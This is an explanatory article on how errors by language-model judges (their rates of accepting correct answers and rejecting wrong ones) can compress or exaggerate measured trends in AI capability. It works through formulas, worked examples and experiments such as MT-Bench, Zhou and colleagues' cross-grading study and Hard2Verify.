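# Do language-model judges understate or overstate trends in AI capability?

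## What a language-model judge measures, and why its errors matter for trends

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares the outputs of other models, called generators. Researchers use judges for answers that are too free-form for a simple program to check, such as essays, proofs and business plans. Many measures of AI progress come from running successive generators on the same benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) and plotting their scores as a curve. If a judge gave those scores, the curve reflects both changes in the generators' work and the judge's errors, which can make the curve flatter or steeper than the real improvement.

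### Why models came to grade models

A program can mark a multiple-choice test with an answer key, but nobody can write a key for a travel blog post about Hawaii, a task in an early chatbot benchmark. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older ways of grading such tasks. Experts can weigh context and detail, but they are expensive, hard to recruit in large numbers and not always consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the wording a text shares with a reference text, are fast and perfectly repeatable, but they do badly on stories or instructions, where a good answer can use different words from the reference.

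A language model can follow grading instructions written in plain English and apply them quickly to large numbers of answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, supply the reward signal in training and filter synthetic training data.

Human grading is expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their graders, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. Harder material needs graders who are harder to find. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, call high-quality annotation an increasing bottleneck for machine learning. *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science questions, gives the same reason for considering language-model judges, though it grants that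 human assessment is more reliable.

Measuring a trend also requires the same grading standard at every point, which money alone cannot guarantee. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions graded by human experts, lists as a limitation that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organization loses access to the experts who took part. A new panel would produce different numbers. A frozen judge, which researchers keep unchanged while the generators improve, seems to avoid this problem, provided they really can keep it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues warn that their examples, which came from one specific version of GPT-4, may not be fully reproducible with later versions.

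### Kinds of judging, on one example

Zheng and colleagues give an example that shows the main formats. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another answered $295.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one case, GPT-4 as judge picked an answer of $295 and called it correct. It listed the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295 instead of $280. When given the question by itself, GPT-4 answered $280.

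In absolute scoring, the judge sees one answer and either grades it, often from 1 to 10, or marks it correct or incorrect. A sound judge would mark both totals incorrect. Rubric scoring splits the grade into stated criteria. For the bookshop sum, a rubric might give one point for each correct subtotal and one for the correct total. The bare answer "$295" would then earn nothing, while an answer with correct subtotals but a wrong total would earn three points out of four. For a summary or an essay, the criteria might be accuracy, coherence and completeness, each on its own scale.

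Any of these formats can include a reference, which is a correct answer, model solution or marking scheme for the judge to read alongside the work. If the reference gives "$280", the judge only has to compare 295 with that number. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials with the default instructions, 6 when told to solve the problem first, and 3 when given a reference.

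Twenty trials with one judge is a small sample, but the set-up helps explain the failures. The researchers had GPT-4 write the reference answer separately beforehand, so the reference gave it no new knowledge. The failures came largely from reading a wrong answer while grading. In one trial, GPT-4 was told to solve the problem itself first, but it copied into its working a chatbot's wrong count of the whole numbers that satisfy an inequality (20 instead of 19).

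The judging format also affects how well scores can be compared over time. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 66 for twelve, and a win rate means little without knowing the opponent. Absolute scoring needs only one pass per answer, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences and to produce scores that shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

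### The 2023 MT-Bench study

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) names the study by Zheng and colleagues as one of two that helped establish the use of language models as judges. The study's benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Language-model judges compared all the pairs of answers, and 58 people with expert-level skills compared samples of the pairs, casting about 3,000 votes. The study also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the reply they prefer.

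GPT-4's verdicts famously matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. On the first question of each pair, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders in 85% of cases, and the human graders agreed with one another in 81%. Those figures exclude ties, which include the cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, where guessing would give 33%.

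GPT-4's slightly higher agreement rate does not make it a better grader than the humans, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat human agreement on this measure just by siding with the majority.

Three features of the study limit what it can show about trends. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and successive versions of a good model are often closely matched. GPT-4 was both the strongest judge and the strongest generator in the set, so it never had to grade work by a model better than itself. Finally, the standard throughout was human preference, which doesn't separate accuracy, relevance and creativity.

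Zheng and colleagues named three biases that researchers have studied since, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) still lists all three as known weaknesses of judges.

- **Position bias** is a preference for an answer because of where it stands. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 only 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts went to whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdict holds.
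- **Verbosity bias** is a preference for length. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. Later experiments examine length and style much more closely.
- **Self-enhancement bias**, now more often called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs of other models. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 showed no such effect. The judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias was real.

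### True score, measured score and the judge's two error rates

The true score of a generator is the share of its answers that are correct, or good by whatever standard the judge stands in for. The measured score is the share that the judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the gap between them with two properties of the judge:

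- The acceptance of correct answers, or p, is the probability that the judge accepts an answer that is in fact correct. Statisticians call it sensitivity or the true positive rate.
- The rejection of wrong answers, or q, is the probability that the judge rejects an answer that is in fact wrong. Statisticians call it specificity or the true negative rate.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish a judge that rejects good work from one that accepts bad work. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything. It accepts all good work (p = 1) and rejects no bad work (q = 0), so every generator scores 100%.

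Errors of this sort do not average out over many questions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the social-science distinction between random error, which makes results vary on repetition, and systematic error, which pushes results in one direction. Adding more questions to a benchmark reduces random error but not systematic error.

Even the true score, which a perfect judge would report, does not directly measure a capability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that reading "passed 430 of 500 questions" as "has strong reasoning ability" means inferring a hidden property of the system from its answers to those questions.

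### Three questions that a single number runs together

Imagine a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and three generations of a model with true scores of 40%, 60% and 80%. Out of 100 answers from the oldest model, 40 are correct and the judge accepts 32 of those. It also accepts 18 of the 60 wrong ones, for a measured score of 50%. The same count gives 60% for the middle model and 70% for the newest. (The count reduces to a short formula.)

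The oldest model's score is ten points too high, the middle model's is exact, and the newest model's is ten points too low. A level error is the difference between one generator's measured and true scores at one time. Inflation is a level error in which the measured score is too high.

Rankings often stay the same even when scores change. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers retrained the leading image-recognition designs from scratch on a noisy collection of web data, chosen to resemble the standard ImageNet dataset only in size. The designs ranked in the same order, although accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. This evidence concerns datasets rather than judges, but a judge can also rank models correctly and still get their scores wrong.

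The true gain per generation was 20 points, but the judge measured only 10. The difference between the measured and true gains is a trend error, called compression when the measured gain is smaller. The judge could still be used for a leaderboard because it ranks the generations correctly, but a forecast of AI progress based on its scores would understate the gains by a factor of two.

Inflated scores can therefore make the curve either flatter or steeper. In the example, the judge inflated the oldest model's score, which made the curve flatter. Suppose instead that the middle model's mistakes are much harder to spot, and the judge accepts 60% of them. The middle model's measured score becomes 72%, and its measured gain over the oldest model is 22 points instead of the true 20, so inflation makes the curve steeper.

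If a judge's error rates change from one generator to the next, a real gain can appear as a loss. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge with a p of 90% and a q of 95% compares a revised system with the current one. The revised system is 2 points better, but if the judge is three percentage points less likely to accept its correct answers, the measured result is a loss of a quarter of a point. Fiedler likewise treats comparisons between models as more fragile than estimates for a single model, since the judge may not err equally on both models.

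### Two opposed claims

One argument is that judges understate progress because they cannot credit work they don't understand. You and colleagues argue that a judge without the relevant facts must rely on its prior beliefs, and may penalize valid approaches that are new to it. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, reason that more sophisticated responses require stronger judges. If so, the p of a frozen judge should fall as generators improve, and fall furthest on the answers that represent the most progress.

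Chehbouni and colleagues maintain that weakness at a task can undermine a model as a judge of that task. They also report the usual counterargument, that checking is easier than doing, and its older form in machine translation, where a model that can translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad. Giving the judge a reference answer removes some of the problem, but the best open-ended work often has no reference. A judge that is weak at the task may also err in either direction, since it may miss the flaws in a bad answer as easily as the merits of a brilliant one.

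The opposing claim is that judges overstate progress because they give answers undeserved credit for being polished or coming from a related model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that benchmarks suggest continuous progress partly because judges reward confident fabrication that matches their own preferences. Chehbouni and colleagues note that judges tend to inflate scores for models from their own family and are influenced by surface cues such as length. In the terms above, q is low for wrong answers that are fluent, long or familiar in style.

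A low q alone does not steepen the curve, though. If a judge accepts the same share of wrong answers from every generation of models, better models give it fewer wrong answers to accept, so the measured gain is smaller than the real one. The judge overstates the trend only if it is more lenient with newer models, which could happen if they write more convincing mistakes than older models or resemble the judge more closely. This is plausible because developers now train models on judges' verdicts and on data that judges have filtered.

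## How errors in single verdicts change a measured curve

The count used above for three generations of a model works for any true score b. Correct answers that the judge accepts contribute p·b to the measured score, and wrong answers that it accepts contribute (1−q)(1−b):

measured score = p·b + (1−q)(1−b)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the formula as the classical misclassification relationship. Rogan and Gladen solved it for the true score in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using results from an imperfect screening test.

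If p and q stay constant, the measured score plotted against the true score is a straight line, running from 1−q for a generator that gets everything wrong to p for one that gets everything right. With a p of 90% and a q of 80%, every measured score falls between 20% and 90%. Someone reading the chart could easily mistake the 90% ceiling for a plateau in ability. Progress near the top also looks smaller than it is. If a generator halves its true error rate from 10% to 5%, its measured score rises from 83% to 86.5%, so its measured error rate falls by only about a fifth.

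### Why an inflated starting score flattens a trend

Dorner and colleagues call the level error the judge bias. Subtracting b from the formula gives:

judge bias = (1−q)(1−b) − (1−p)·b

A judge's errors affect a generator's measured score in two ways. The judge credits some wrong answers, which raises the score, but this effect shrinks as generators improve. It also withholds credit from some correct answers, which lowers the score, and this effect grows as generators improve. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two effects cancel at a true score of (1−q)/(2−p−q), where p is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and q is the share of wrong answers it rejects. For a judge with a p of 90% and a q of 70%, that score is 75%. This judge overstates the score of every generator below 75% and understates the score of every generator above it.

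A gain is the difference between two scores, so the biases of both models enter into it:

measured gain = true gain + bias for the newer model − bias for the older model

The measured gain is the new model's score minus the old model's, so any bias in the old model's score is subtracted from the gain. Suppose a judge gives an old model 10 points too many and a new model 2 points too many. The measured gain is then 8 points too small. If the judge had given each model 10 points too many, the measured gain would have been correct.

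### The slope of the measured curve

So far p and q have been constants, but they can change as generators improve. Write p′ and q′ for the change in p and q per unit of true score. Differentiating the formula gives the slope, which is the measured gain per unit of true gain:

slope = (p + q − 1) + b·p′ − (1−b)·q′

A slope of 1 means the judge measures gains correctly. A slope between 0 and 1 means it understates them (compression), and a slope above 1 means it overstates them.

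If the judge's error rates never change, only the first term, p + q − 1, remains. It equals 1 only for a perfect judge, so constant errors always compress the measured curve. Statisticians call this term Youden's J, and Fiedler uses it to measure judge quality. A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of zero and produces a flat line however much the generators improve. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and the curve slopes downwards as the generators improve.

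The term b·p′ covers changes in how well the judge recognises correct answers. If p falls as generators improve, p′ is negative and the curve flattens further. The change p′ is multiplied by b because p only matters for correct answers, so a fall in p flattens the curve most when most answers are already correct.

The last term, −(1−b)·q′, covers changes in how well the judge catches mistakes. If q falls, q′ is negative, so the term is positive and the curve becomes steeper. The factor 1−b is the share of wrong answers, so a falling q has its largest effect on hard benchmarks, where most answers are still wrong, and hardly any effect on a benchmark that models have nearly solved.

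Both of the opposed claims about judges fit into this expression. When judges fail to recognize superior work, p falls, and when mistakes become more convincing, q falls. If p and q fall at the same rate, the two effects cancel when half the answers are correct, leaving only the ordinary compression of the first term. The fall in q has more influence when fewer than half are correct, and the fall in p has more when more than half are.

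Treating p and q as functions of the true score is a simplification, because two generators with the same true score can make different kinds of mistakes, and the judge may catch one kind more often than the other. When comparing two particular models, using the formula with each model's own p and q is safer than using the slope.

### Four worked illustrations

The true scores in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

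| Illustration | p | q | True score | Measured score | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant errors | 90% | 80% | 40% to 80% | 48% to 76% | 40 points | 28 points |
| Falling q, hard benchmark | 90% | 68% to 17% | 10% to 30% | 38% to 85% | 20 points | 47 points |
| Falling q, easy benchmark | 90% | 68% to 17% | 70% to 90% | 73% to 89% | 20 points | 17 points |
| Falling p | 95% to 70% | 90% | 40% to 80% | 44% to 58% | 40 points | 14 points |

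With constant error rates, the judge scores the older model 8 points too high and the newer one 4 points too low. The measured gain is therefore 12 points smaller than the real gain, a reduction of almost a third, even though the judge is fairly good.

The two values of q in the middle rows come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which measured them on mathematics problems with one judge and two generators, one weak and one strong. For every hundred answers from each model on the hard benchmark, the judge accepts 9 of the older model's 10 correct answers and about 29 of its 90 wrong ones. It accepts 27 of the newer model's 30 correct answers and about 58 of its 70 wrong ones. Most of the answers behind the newer model's 85% score are therefore wrong, and the measured gain is more than twice the real one.

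The same fall in q has a much smaller effect on the easy benchmark, because the newer model gives only 10 wrong answers per hundred that the judge could mark correct. The extra leniency adds about 5 points to the gain, while ordinary compression removes about 8. With these error rates and a true gain of 20 points, the judge overstates progress if the newer model's true score is below about 84%, and understates it if the score is higher.

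In the last row, the judge rejects nearly all bad work throughout but accepts a shrinking share of good work. The true score doubles from 40% to 80%, but the measured score rises by only 14 points. If p had dropped to 52.5% instead of 70%, the measured score would have stayed at 44%.

A falling q can also bend the curve. Suppose one judge scores five generations of models on a benchmark, and their true scores are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If p stays at 90% while q falls in equal steps from 68% to 17%, the measured scores are 38%, 58%, 74%, 84% and 89%. The true score rises by 20 points each generation, but the measured gain shrinks from about 20 points to 5. Anyone fitting a trend to the measured scores would conclude that progress was slowing.

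All of this assumes that the judge marks each answer either correct or incorrect. Fiedler expects similar problems with judges that give graded or continuous scores, though the corrections differ.

### Pairwise verdicts and Elo gaps

Fiedler points out that the same formula holds for win rates in pairwise judging if b stands for how often people prefer model A. Suppose a judge reverses 15% of verdicts at random, so that p and q are both 85%, and the newer model truly beats the older one 90% of the time. The judge reports 85% of those wins correctly, which gives 76.5%, and turns 15% of the losses into wins, which adds 1.5%, for a measured win rate of 78%.

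Leaderboards usually convert win rates into Elo points, the rating scale from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the Elo scale, odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points. A win rate of 90% means odds of nine to one, or a gap of about 382 points. Reversing a random 15% of the verdicts lowers the win rate to 78%, or odds of about 3.5 to one, which reduces the gap by 42% to about 220 points.

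The judge's errors shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. If the newer model truly wins 55% of the time, its measured win rate is 53.5%, which shrinks the gap by 30%, from about 35 points to about 24. A model that wins every comparison gets a measured win rate of 85%, a gap of about 301 points, which is the largest lead this judge can show. Comparing each new model with one old baseline is therefore a poor way to measure a long run of progress, because the measured lead approaches a ceiling even if the real lead keeps growing.

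Real judges, however, don't reverse verdicts evenly, and Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that it matters a great deal which verdicts they reverse. When two texts are nearly equal in quality, the Bradley–Terry model gives each a roughly even chance of winning, and inconsistent verdicts average out over many comparisons. When the texts are far apart, the model gives one result a high probability, and a reversal counts as strong evidence in the wrong direction. Those reversals tend to push a text's score consistently one way, and they compress the scale.

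Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation in which every judge agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time and the judges differed only in where their errors fell. The rankings got much worse as the errors moved towards pairs that were far apart. They then had six small language models compare pairs of school reading texts and pairs of student essays, all with known human ratings, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge's consistency on far-apart pairs correlated strongly with the accuracy of its ranking (0.90), while its consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly (0.25).

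Those correlations rest on 12 combinations of judge and collection, and the texts were written for or by schoolchildren, so they can't show how judges treat successive generations of models. But they suggest that a uniform 15% reversal rate is a pessimistic assumption. A judge that makes most of its reversals on near-ties should compress an Elo gap by less than calculated above.

### Agreement rates do not settle the direction

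Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. This agreement rate equals p·b + q·(1−b), so it combines p and q, but the slope depends on them separately. Dorner and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias as large as 1−r in either direction.

The proof puts all the disagreements on one side. Suppose a generator has a true score of 60% and the judge agrees with experts on 85 answers out of 100. If all 15 disagreements are wrong answers that the judge accepted, the measured score is 75%. If all 15 are correct answers that the judge rejected, it is 45%. (The generator must produce at least 15 answers of the relevant kind for this to work, which is the proposition's only condition.)

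The uncertainty doubles for a trend, because the judge's bias can run in opposite directions for the older and newer models. If the true scores are 50% and 70%, and agreement is 85% on both models, the measured change could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 50. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1−r), where r is the agreement rate. Leading models often differ by low single digits, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each model to guarantee their order.

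This is a worst case, and most judges will make some errors of both kinds, but large reversals do happen. Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and they underestimated Gemma and overestimated Qwen. On mathematics, where the judges treated the two models more evenly, Gemma was truly ahead by 0.3 points but was scored about 4 points behind.

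These are competing models rather than successive versions, so the comparison doesn't measure a trend. But a chart with only two or three points could show the wrong direction of progress in the same way.

### When a judge marks by its own answers

Dorner and colleagues also describe a judge that answers each question itself and accepts a generator's answer only if the two match. If each question has two possible answers and every generator is strictly better than the judge, this judge ranks the generators in exactly the reverse of their true order (Proposition 1). Strictly better means that a generator correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others.

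Suppose the judge would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an older generator gets 85 right, including all of the judge's 80. The generator matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. Its measured score is therefore 95%. A newer generator gets 95 right, shares only 5 mistakes with the judge and receives 85%. A perfect generator would share none of the judge's mistakes and receive 80%, the lowest score of the three.

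In general, the measured score is the judge's own accuracy plus the generator's error rate, so each point of real progress lowers the measured score by a point. The slope formula gives the same result. The judge accepts every wrong answer, so q is 0, and p is the judge's own accuracy divided by b, so p falls as b rises. With these values, the slope is −1.

The assumptions are strong, but each has some basis. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work on real classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), in which the better of two was mostly better case by case, not just on average. It is also realistic to assume that a judge marks by its own answer, since in case studies by Zhou and colleagues, judges without a reference answer tended to write their own solution and compare the generator's with it.

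The effect is weaker when questions have more than two options, because two wrong answers can then differ. If the judge and the generator in the example had given the same wrong answer to only half of the questions they both missed, the older generator would have scored 87.5% and the newer one 82.5%. The order would still have been wrong, but the drop would have been smaller. If they had never given the same wrong answer, every generator would have scored 80%, the judge's own accuracy, and the curve would have been flat.

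The result depends more on the requirement that generators be strictly better than the judge. If the older generator fails some questions that the judge can answer, the newer one can raise its measured score by getting those right. A judge that marks by its own answers can credit only that kind of progress. The measured curve therefore rises while generators catch up with the judge, then flattens or falls as more of their gains come on questions that the judge gets wrong.

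Dorner and colleagues illustrate the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by replacing the answer key with the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the test right. They started with Claude Sonnet's answers and simulated better models by correcting more and more of the wrong ones. This setup differs slightly from the proposition's, because the questions have four options and the simulated models are strictly better than Claude but not necessarily better than GPT-4.

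A more realistic test used Llama-3-70B, which gets 79% right, to mark the ten models that led a public MMLU ranking in July 2024. The resulting order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. This fits the looser version of the argument, because real models improve partly on questions the judge can answer.

Low accuracy alone does not scramble the rankings. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gives the right label only 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, and it ranked the MMLU models almost perfectly. Its errors were independent of the models' errors, so p and q were the same for every model. On four-option questions, p is 60% and q is about 87%, which gives a slope of 0.47. Such a judge would work for a leaderboard, but the gains it measured would be less than half the true gains.

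### Work that a judge can check but could not produce

Proposition 1 fails if the judge can recognise a correct answer that it could not have found. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. A judge that does this isn't comparing the answer with its own, so its p can stay high for generators far better than itself. Dorner and colleagues accept this exception, since their theory covers tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do. The exception also applies to the limit they derive on how many expert labels a judge can save.

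How far the exception applies depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models verify logic and mathematics problems more easily than questions that require recalling a fact. This makes sense because a derivation contains steps that a judge can follow, whereas a judge that does not know a date or name can only compare the answer with its own guess, which is very close to the situation in Proposition 1.

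The evidence on facts is mixed, however. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found no advantage for verification on the factual questions in Natural Questions. In its own experiments with invented facts, verification had an advantage only during one phase of the model's exposure to the data. It also cites a study of a different kind of task in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

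A correct reference answer extends the exception to questions that the judge could not otherwise check. The judge no longer needs its own answer, which removes the cause of the reversal. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the models under test solve each problem from scratch, while the judges already have the answer, a model solution or both. The paper argues that checking a proof against a known answer is strictly easier than producing a proof, so the judges don't need to be among the strongest models.

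Even then, a judge's errors still shrink the measured gain. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, the measured score rises 0.9 points for each point of true gain, so a true gain of 20 points is measured as 18.

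## Experiments on problems with known answers

Researchers can measure p and q directly on problems that have an answer key. They hide the key from the judge, collect its verdicts, and then use the key to count how many correct answers the judge accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected. Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment of this kind most relevant to trends, because they examined problem difficulty and generator strength separately.

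### Fifteen models marking each other's work

The 15 models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). Each model served as both a generator and a judge. The problems, drawn from 12 benchmarks, included 2,347 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions; 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions; and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language, including some graduate-level science.

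Every generator attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers then picked eight attempts per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible. Each judge read an attempt without a reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and labeled the attempt correct or incorrect. A problem counted as hard if the generators rarely solved it.

An attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, even if it was a lucky guess with bad working. An elegant solution scored no higher than a clumsy one, so the experiment can show only whether judges recognise right answers, not excellent ones.

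### Correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty. In all three subjects, p rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while q showed no clear pattern. Judges were most likely to withhold credit on problems that few models could solve.

In one of their cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, and the bags match if he moves either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, worked out 1/5 for itself and marked 1/3 wrong.

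To find out how common this was, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. On the hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. This count depends on GPT-4.1-mini's reading, although it had the answer key. It found no such mistake in the other three-fifths or so, which suggests that a judge's failure to solve the problem is a large cause of low p but not the only one.

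On the hardest reasoning questions, some judges did worse than a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues trace this to questions with only three possible answers. A judge that chooses a wrong option and marks against it will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong ones. This is a real example of a judge marking by its own answers.

### Wrong answers from strong models

The strength of the generator affected q much more than p. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in mathematics, q was 68% for wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for those from Qwen3-32B, the two rates used in the worked cases above. The researchers compared generators on the same set of problems, so the fall in q does not come from stronger models failing on harder questions.

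The judge and the stronger generator in that pair are both Qwen models, which might have made the judge more lenient. But q fell in all three subjects and for nearly every judge, including judges from other model families, so the shared family is unlikely to be the main reason.

The researchers attribute this to weak models making mistakes that are visible in their written reasoning. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to find the chance that two people, each choosing from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but a few lines later it counted that same case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in its answer looks wrong.

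GPT-4.1-mini's reading of 98,782 wrong answers supports this. Contradictions, basic slips and missing final answers became less common as generators got stronger.

Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a larger judge (Qwen3-235B), with two judges that reason at length before answering, and with two different sets of judging instructions. Each time, p still fell on harder problems and q still fell with stronger generators. Using a better judge also helped less as the generators improved, since the gap in q between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed. With the strongest generator on the reasoning questions, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and the smaller judge rejected slightly more.

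Meanwhile, p rose a little as generators got stronger, and came close to 100% for the strongest. This counts against the idea that judges fail to credit work by models better than themselves. But the comparison covers only problems that every generator solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it leaves out those that only the strongest models can solve, which best show progress. Those problems are also hard, and judges reject correct answers most often on hard problems.

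### Fixed tests and tests that get harder

On a fixed test, the mix of correct answers changes as generators improve. Weak generators solve mostly easy problems, and stronger ones also solve the hard problems on which judges withhold credit. The average p can therefore fall even if the judge treats each problem as before.

In a hypothetical test with 50 easy and 50 hard problems, the judge accepts 95% of correct answers to the easy problems and 70% to the hard ones. An older model solves 40 easy and 5 hard problems, so p, the share of its correct answers that the judge accepts, is 92%. A newer model solves 47 easy and 30 hard problems, and p drops to 85%.

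At the same time, q falls because the newer model's mistakes are harder to spot, which pushes its score up. If q falls from 68% to 17%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B, the measured scores are 59% and 85%, a gain of 26 points compared with a true gain of 32. If q had stayed at 68%, the measured gain would have been only 14 points. The curve looks roughly right because two large errors partly cancel, with the judge's growing leniency offsetting most of the compression.

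Benchmark makers often replace a test with a harder one once models get most of it right, and they expect scores to drop. A judge's errors can hide that drop. Suppose an older model has a true score of 80% on the old edition, where the judge accepts 95% of correct answers (p) and rejects 68% of wrong ones (q). A newer model has a true score of 20% on the new edition, where p falls to 80% because the problems are harder and q falls to 17% because the model is stronger. The measured score is 82% in both cases.

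The new edition would look no harder than the old one, although four-fifths of the answers to it would be wrong. Later progress on it would not show either, because the judge accepts 80% of correct answers (p) and 83% of wrong ones (1 − q). A rise in the true score from 20% to 80% would lower the measured score by about two points.

### Single steps in olympiad solutions

An answer key that contains only final answers cannot test how judges grade proofs, where every step has to hold. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade solutions step by step, which took more than 500 hours of work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions to 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 1,080 of the steps correct. A step that relied on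 an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound.

The researchers then tested 29 judges on the same steps. The table gives p and q for seven of the judges. The last column gives the slope calculated from each pair of rates with the slope formula, assuming both rates stay constant as generators improve.

| Judge | p | q | Measured gain for a true gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
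| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 13.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 1.7 |

The weak judges in this table accept almost everything, right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B could not have written most of these solutions, yet it accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Accepting almost everything makes scores far too high and flattens the trend. If these judges understated progress because they could not credit work beyond their own ability, their p should be low, but it is high.

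Pandit and colleagues examined errors made by ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open judges. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general but proved it for only one input. The human marker objected, but the judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The judge also accepted a proof by cases that had left out a case.

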